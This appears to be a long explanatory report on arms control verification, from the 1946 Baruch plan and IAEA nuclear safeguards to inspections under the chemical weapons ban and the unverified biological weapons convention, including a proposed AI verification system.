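Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* presents the view that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. Sincerity seems to have varied between the people involved and over time. The consultants believed in their scheme. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and preferred no agreement to one that made real concessions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe,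 the administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame. They think Gromyko's proposal was mostly propaganda as well.

Other scholars put more weight on the plan's terms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. That is probably true, but it cannot be the whole explanation if Stalin would have refused a fairer plan too. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, which would make Stalin himself an important reason for the failure.

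### The scientists who wanted a world government

Atomic scientists had campaigned for international control since 1945, and their standing was one reason the Acheson-Lilienthal report got a hearing. They were less effective at defending it. Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and the historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists spent far more effort on that fight than on analysing the international plan. Baruch's appointment surprised them. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

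Some thinkers, including Einstein and Bertrand Russell, wanted to go beyond an Atomic Development Authority to a world government. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), Russell thought science would bring appalling suffering unless the world had a single government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. The government came first because the other three conditions depended on it.

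Advocates of world government had a point that the smaller plan was weak. Because every state would keep its army, the Authority could only warn of a seizure, while a world government could in principle prevent one. But a ruler who would not let foreign geologists inspect his uranium was even less likely to hand over his troops. Russell proposed to overcome such resistance by threatening war, and one listener remembered him recommending an atomic attack.

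The campaigners also faced government scrutiny for their views. The Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin, and the FBI's file on Einstein eventually passed 1,500 pages. Pugwash, a series of conferences on science and security, is the most lasting organisation to come out of Russell and Einstein's work. It has almost no central authority, and independent national groups run most of its meetings.

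### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or more skilful diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success required much larger changes, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two sides with equal bombs and armies. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so nobody can be sure that smaller changes would have failed.

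The episode counts against the idea that no serious government would ever propose level four. The only country with the bomb proposed it within a year of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nine other members of the commission voted in favour. A terrible war and the destruction of the two cities had made people willing to consider it. But a government can propose a policy without wanting it very much, and support in Washington faded within months.

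The failure is most relevant to cases where one side has a technology and its rival is close behind. The leader wants proof before it gives anything up, and the follower wants to catch up before it allows inspections. Two equal powers would find it easier to exchange matching concessions. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

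Governments never created the Atomic Development Authority, so its rejection doesn't show whether it would have worked. The consultants also predicted that inspectors alone would not be enough, and later events provided a partial test of that. The United Nations closed its atomic energy commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects plants but leaves them under national control.

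## How far did nuclear inspection get after that failure?

Nuclear inspectors now check material in almost every country that has promised not to build a bomb, but they check very little in the countries that already have bombs. Governments took about forty years to get this far, and they tightened the rules mainly after someone had evaded them.

### From a fuel bank to a treaty

President Eisenhower made the next major American proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers hand some of their fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors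 for global nuclear safety* describes the arrangement as a kind of bank and adds that only a few states wanted to take part.

The IAEA began work in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody used its help to make weapons. Countries accepted inspectors more readily because they could expect reactors and training in return. But countries could also use civilian help to develop nuclear explosives. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

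Early safeguards covered only particular reactors or batches of fuel, usually those whose supplier insisted on inspection. A government could put one reactor under inspection and make plutonium in another.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed that gap for the countries that joined. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They could also share in civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

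The treaty now has 191 parties, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty let them keep their bombs, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Critics have long objected that the arrangement divides the world into classes of states, and Hatz expects any similar club for AI to face the same complaint.

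Comprehensive safeguards agreements, which put these safeguards into practice, date from the early 1970s. They cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but inspectors mostly checked what the government had declared, at agreed points inside declared plants.

### What Iraq and North Korea changed

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited regularly. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found that Iraq had been working on enriching uranium in secret for years. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where inspectors had been checking the declared fuel in other buildings. One of Iraq's methods used large electromagnets. It was well known, but the United States had largely abandoned it after the Second World War, and nobody had been looking for it in Iraq. The consultants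 of 1946 had worried about factories that used an unknown method.

The IAEA caught North Korea much sooner. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, and so had probably made more than it admitted.

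In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's planning document *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea "if and when requested".

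Governments responded to both cases with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, workshops that make enrichment equipment and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The board had already asked countries to report a new plant when they decide to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

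These changes would have helped a great deal in Iraq, where the problem was detection, but much less in North Korea, where inspectors had detected the problem and other states couldn't agree on a response that worked. The protocol is also voluntary. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, reports that for 2025 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states that had accepted the protocol.

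That is well under half of the 191 states that had safeguards agreements in June 2025, according to the IAEA. But 100 of the 190 states under safeguards in 2023 had a "small quantities protocol", by the IAEA's count. These countries have little or no nuclear material, and inspectors have little to check in most of them.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Under safeguards, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports changes to the IAEA and supplies the design of every plant. Inspectors then visit to check the accounts against what is there. They count and weigh the containers, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

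Inspectors can look for missing material by checking a random sample. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody has emptied four of them. Inspectors who measure 100 cans at random have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one empty can. If they measure 175, the chance is 90 percent. But a thief could instead take a little from every can, so inspectors also need to measure some of them very precisely.

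Inspectors worry about a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a country could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, but they aren't especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

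A plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder is harder to check than a store. Inspectors there use a material balance:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The material balance would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, but real measurements have errors. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurement error at a plant handling that much is 1 percent, the balance is uncertain by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

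Inspectors can't accuse a government of theft every time the balance is slightly off, so the smallest loss they could reliably detect is larger than the measurement error. If the 1 percent is one standard deviation, and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss, the loss must be about 3.3 times the error. Calculating the balance more often helps them detect sudden thefts.

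| How often the plant closes its books | Plutonium handled | Error at 1% | Loss that inspectors would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (nearly 3) |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg (less than 1) |

Weekly balances are difficult because much of the plutonium is inside pipes and tanks that are in use. No single weekly balance would show a theft of 150 grams a week either, though the thief would have nearly 8 kg after a year. Adding up the weeks helps if the measurement errors are random, because they partly cancel out. But if an instrument always reads 1 percent low, the errors accumulate, and the uncertainty at the end of the year is 80 kg again.

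This happened at Japan's older plant at Tokai. In 2003 officials reported a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, built up over about 25 years, and later cut the figure to 59 kg after recalculating. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but the material balance couldn't have ruled out theft, which is why inspectors don't rely on it alone.

Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record movements that don't match the accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles of dust can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner says. They also buy satellite images to look for new buildings. According to the IAEA, its inspectors verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and collected 600 environmental samples in 2023. They carried out 3,136 verifications on the ground and spent 14,302 days in the field.

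Inspection takes far fewer people than the consultants of 1946 expected. They thought a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, while the IAEA has "over 275" for the whole world, according to one of its brochures. The IAEA reports that its safeguards department had 858 staff in 2022, a regular budget of €152 million and another €26 million in extra contributions. That is about €60,000 for each verification on the ground, including laboratories and overheads.

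The amount of material is enormous, though. According to American Nuclear Society figures from around 2018, safeguards covered 212,814 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb. Most of it was plutonium still inside used fuel. Losing track of one part in ten thousand would leave enough for about 21 bombs unaccounted for.

### Who owns Europe's plutonium?

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, went further than the IAEA. It legally owns its members' civilian enriched uranium and plutonium, which puts it partly at level four on the ladder of control and closer than any other working body to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to sign supply contracts. Euratom also has its own inspectors, as Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* describes, and they work alongside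 the IAEA's.

Unlike the IAEA, Euratom can also punish companies directly, up to taking away their nuclear material. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after it broke the rules.

But this ownership gives Euratom limited control. Whoever lawfully holds the material may use it more or less as they like, and national companies run the plants. If a member government seized its own reactors, Euratom would have a good legal case but no guards to stop it. The arrangement has probably lasted because the members are allies and none has tried this. It shows that governments, at least among allies, will accept international legal ownership of bomb material if they can keep the plants.

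### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine countries that have it today: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

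This is a much better outcome than people feared, but Kennedy's figure is a weak benchmark. He was warning about what could happen without new agreements, so he had a reason to make the prospect sound bad. Many of the countries on such lists had the engineers to build a bomb but no firm plan to do so.

Another explanation is that the United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less need for their own bombs, and in the 1970s pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. That doesn't explain why Sweden and Switzerland, which had no such alliance, also stopped. Cost may have put off some governments, though Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor.

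The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because nearly every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and all have bombs, but they may have stayed out because they wanted them. Iraq joined and cheated. The treaty probably did most in combination with the alliances. West Germany could more easily agree not to build a bomb if it knew that its neighbours were under inspection too, and American officials could ask an ally to keep a promise it had already made. Inspectors can't be credited with all the countries that might have built bombs but didn't, though it would be just as hard to show that they made no difference.

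### Iran after the bombing

Inspectors had found serious problems in Iran before Israel attacked it. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and complained that it had stopped reporting new plants at the design stage. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked that day, the United States later joined in, and inspectors have still not seen the plant.

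The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further for a standard bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a single significant quantity of such material within one month (IAEA, 2025), but by December 2026 it had been unable to check any of this stockpile for about a year and a half.

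Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, after an agreement in Cairo, but not to the bombed ones, according to an IAEA (2025) statement. Then the United States and Israel began a new war on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

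On 15 November, the Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026) published a note in which Iran's mission in Vienna argues that Iran's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. But according to the EEAS statement, Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

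Both sides have a point. The agreement has no exemption for war, but a government under attack has an obvious reason not to show foreigners what survived. Soviet officials had a similar fear of inspection in 1946. Libnanews points out that being unable to verify the stockpile isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it.

Iran is a bad precedent for inspection in another way. It was bombed even though it had stayed in the treaty and kept admitting inspectors to its declared plants, while North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and was not bombed. A government considering a bomb might conclude that the dangerous position is to have enough enriched uranium to alarm its enemies but no weapon to deter them. Inspectors can't do much about that, because other governments decide whether to use force.

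### The United States and Russia without limits

The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't cap American and Russian arsenals. The two governments agreed on limits between themselves, starting with SALT I in 1972, and inspected each other without any international agency. The number of warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to a count by the Swedish institute SIPRI, cited by Geo News. The treaties were not the only cause, since much of the fall came when the Cold War ended and neither side wanted so many warheads.

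New START, the last of these agreements, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The limits lasted well beyond the inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

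The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump didn't take up the offer and asked for a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said extending the old treaty would not have been in American interests even if legally possible. He complained that it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and put no limit on China.

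The Kremlin said the next day that both sides saw the need for talks soon. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

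China refuses limits because its arsenal is much smaller than its rivals'. It has more than 600 warheads, while AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. Stalin was in a similar position in 1946, when a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. China may become more interested in a treaty if it reaches rough parity, but that could take many years, and the world would have many more warheads by then.

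The missing American and Russian limits also came up at the treaty review conference, which met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members must agree unanimously and last did so in 2010. Negotiators kept weakening the text to try to reach agreement, and by the last day they had removed the mention of Iran's "non-compliance", the concern about North Korea's programme and the direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

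Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the previous two to fail. Jiji Press points to disagreements about disarmament. Either way, the treaty remains in force and inspections continue, because neither depends on a conference document. But the bargain of 1968 has been damaged. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and no such negotiations are taking place.

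### A test ban that works without being law

The test ban treaty has a working monitoring network but no legal force, the reverse of New START in its last years. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*), but its ratification was not one of those still needed for entry into force. The network also has money problems, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

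The informal ban came under more strain in late 2025. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation, and Russia said it would test only if the United States did first. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

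That doesn't settle the American accusations, because a country can learn something from explosions too small for the sensors to detect reliably. Inspectors could visit a suspected test site if the treaty were in force, but the United States, Russia and China are among the countries keeping it from taking effect.

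## Why do chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons none?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons ban, employs roughly 500 people in The Hague. The biological weapons ban has a four-person support unit in Geneva that organises meetings and collects paperwork.

The texts of the two bans are very similar. Unlike the nuclear treaty, both apply equally to every member, so no member may keep a stockpile. Both use the same test for dual-use materials, the "general purpose criterion". CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the test forbids all relevant materials unless a country holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A government laboratory may make a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a tonne. The test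 also covers weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Negotiations on chemical and biological weapons separated around 1970. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of both in war, but countries could still make and store them. Negotiators dealt with biological weapons first because that looked easy. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and many generals doubted they were useful. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, so governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without any, and it took effect in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention took another two decades, opening for signature in 1993 and taking effect in 1997.

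### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Governments declare the plants that handle more than certain amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors visit some of those plants.

| Group | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
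| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | For most of them, declaration above one tonne a year; 48 hours' notice of inspection |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200; 120 hours' notice |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Inspection of plants making more than 200 tonnes a year; 120 hours' notice |

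Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its equipment and look for signs of a Schedule 1 chemical. They sometimes take samples. Their instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of listed chemicals and displays only the matches, so the company's recipe stays secret.

The 2027 budget restores industry inspections to 241 a year, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026. Members have declared roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years. They visit plants with the most dangerous chemicals much more often, but a plant that makes an ordinary solvent could easily go decades without an inspection.

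The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can shield unrelated secrets and has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors in, which is long enough to move some drums but not to dismantle a factory.

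Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might find nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but governments have had almost thirty years to get used to nobody using it.

Countries outside the treaty lose access to some trade in chemicals. Members may not sell them Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and need a written assurance about the final use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. The treaty has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

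### The stockpiles are gone, but the weapons are not

Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling 72,304 tonnes. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed its last rockets in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon that armies had ready to use.

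The figure covers only what governments declared, and Syria showed how much that could leave out. In August 2013, Bashar al-Assad's forces attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with nerve gas, killing more than 1,400 people, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria joined the treaty within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year, but Assad kept using chemical weapons, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Some of the later attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's schedules and is bought in bulk by water companies.

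In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The attacks had largely stopped by then because Assad was winning the war.

The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. They found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as the OPCW announced in May 2026, and Syria got its vote back in July, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in November a team also found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Assad had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

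Poisoners need far less material than armies, and a factory inspector has practically no chance of finding a poison that fits in a perfume bottle. In 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had nothing to do with him, later died from it. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poison in 2020. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* says that Russia "highly likely" killed him in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. Russia denies all of this. The OPCW's laboratories identified the nerve agents, and its members added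 the Novichok family to Schedule 1 in 2019.

The largest current dispute is about tear gas in Ukraine. Police may use it, but the treaty forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of using it to drive soldiers out of trenches so they can be shot. In November 2024, two OPCW-approved laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and the soil beside it, both taken from a trench attacked that September. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* presented this as evidence against Russia, but the laboratory results alone could not show who had dropped the grenade.

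Two years later, a Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW help, blamed Russia. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that it relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which investigators say shows the grenade falling from a drone. Ukraine also says it traced the grenade to a Russian state factory and a military arsenal, according to *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* (UNN, 2026). This is good evidence for one attack. The total of more than 14,000 is Ukraine's own claim, made during a war, and Russia denies using such weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (The Straits Times) reports that on 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

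The OPCW may have trouble doing even its present work. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that it was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, were paying late. Homeland Security News Wire quotes her saying the organisation might have to cut core activities, including work in Syria.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing it, the Soviet leadership started building the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that also made real vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

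In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

People who had worked on the programme provided the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where equipment such as chambers for testing germs in aerosols convinced them. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let the two countries visit more sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

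Biological weapons have not spread as widely as people feared fifty years ago, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit. That may well be right, but it is hard to be confident in a treaty that has no inspectors and that tens of thousands of people violated for almost two decades before outsiders could prove it.

### What went wrong in 2001

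The discoveries in the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded governments to try to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have made countries declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, asked countries to clarify doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator rejected a nearly complete draft protocol of about 200 pages. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The United States also worried that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls. It objected to the whole approach, so redrafting would not have helped. Because the talks ran by consensus, they stopped.

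The American objections conflict, because more thorough visits would have caught more cheats but exposed more secrets. Several European allies thought a weak protocol was better than none, but American officials thought it would be worse because it would give cheats a clean record. Neither side could prove its case without trying the protocol.

The United States had a particular reason to protect its biodefence laboratories. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including one in which the government had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The plant made only harmless bacteria and was built to test whether intelligence agencies would notice it. American officials said the work was legal because it was defensive, but an inspector who found the same plant in another country might not have believed that explanation.

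### Another working group, and an AI system that has not appeared

For two decades afterwards, members mostly exchanged information. Each is supposed to report yearly on its laboratories, but only about half do. The convention now has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The complaints procedure has had one serious test. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, ten members abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Very little evidence supported the accusation, but any of those three could have vetoed a well-founded one too. Under the chemical treaty, 31 governments would have to vote to stop a challenge inspection.

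The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack, under rules that date from 1990. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of those rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. A review could modernise the rules, or it could let governments that fear an investigation restrict them.

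In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its draft would create a scientific advisory body, with a core committee of up to 25 experts, and another body to help poorer countries. It would also expand the support unit, though the new staff numbers were still blank in February 2026.

The members have agreed that the conference due in 2027 should set up another working group on verification. Even that is progress, since they could hardly discuss the subject for the previous twenty years. But they still disagree about whether the group should consider "possible legally-binding measures". Some governments insist that verification is meaningless unless it is legally binding, while others want to consider voluntary measures as well.

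By the end of August 2026, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, up from roughly 60 percent at the start of February. That figure overstates the progress, because the hardest passages were still unresolved and any government can still reject the whole package. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States was also alone in its position on several points. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

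In September 2025, President Trump seemed to offer a way past all this when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". After 24 years of American resistance, this surprised nearly everybody. Fluegel (2025) recalls in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought diplomats should use the political opening without worrying too much about the technical details.

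There turned out to be no technical details. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the United States published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks. It held one lunchtime event, where Thomas DiNanno, the American arms control official, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his speech but did not connect it to AI. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting the same day.

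The following August, American negotiators were questioning the words "legally binding" in the draft on verification. The White House had also lost most of the roughly 30 biosecurity specialists it had under President Biden, and at times had nobody working only on biosecurity, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which relays *The Washington Post*. The pledge had achieved little beyond making it harder for American officials to say that verification is impossible in principle.

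### Why biology is harder to inspect

Armies counted their chemical arsenals in thousands of tonnes, and making that much requires a large plant and buying a lot of ingredients. A biological weapons programme can start from a vial and use the same fermenters as a vaccine maker. A single bacterium that divides every half hour could in theory become about a billion in 15 hours, so inspectors can't compare what went into a laboratory with what came out, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium.

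Evidence of biological weapons is also harder to interpret. Sarin in a pesticide factory has no innocent explanation, but a laboratory with anthrax may be working on a vaccine. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 laboratories, two of which are secretly making weapons, and flag 90 percent of the guilty ones and 5 percent of the innocent ones. They would flag about 52 laboratories, of which 50 would be innocent. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 percent, as it might be for a chemical with no legitimate use there, they would flag about three, and two would probably be guilty. An AI system that scanned scientific papers and purchases would have the same problem as the biological inspectors, so it could suggest where to look but could hardly settle an accusation.

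Fluegel reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification of the biological ban may be impossible for this reason. Past inspections are a little more encouraging. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. The experts who visited the Soviet institutes in 1991 also recognised the weapons work there. But both programmes were enormous, Iraq had lost a war and had to let inspectors in, and the visitors to the Soviet Union had a defector to tell them where to go.

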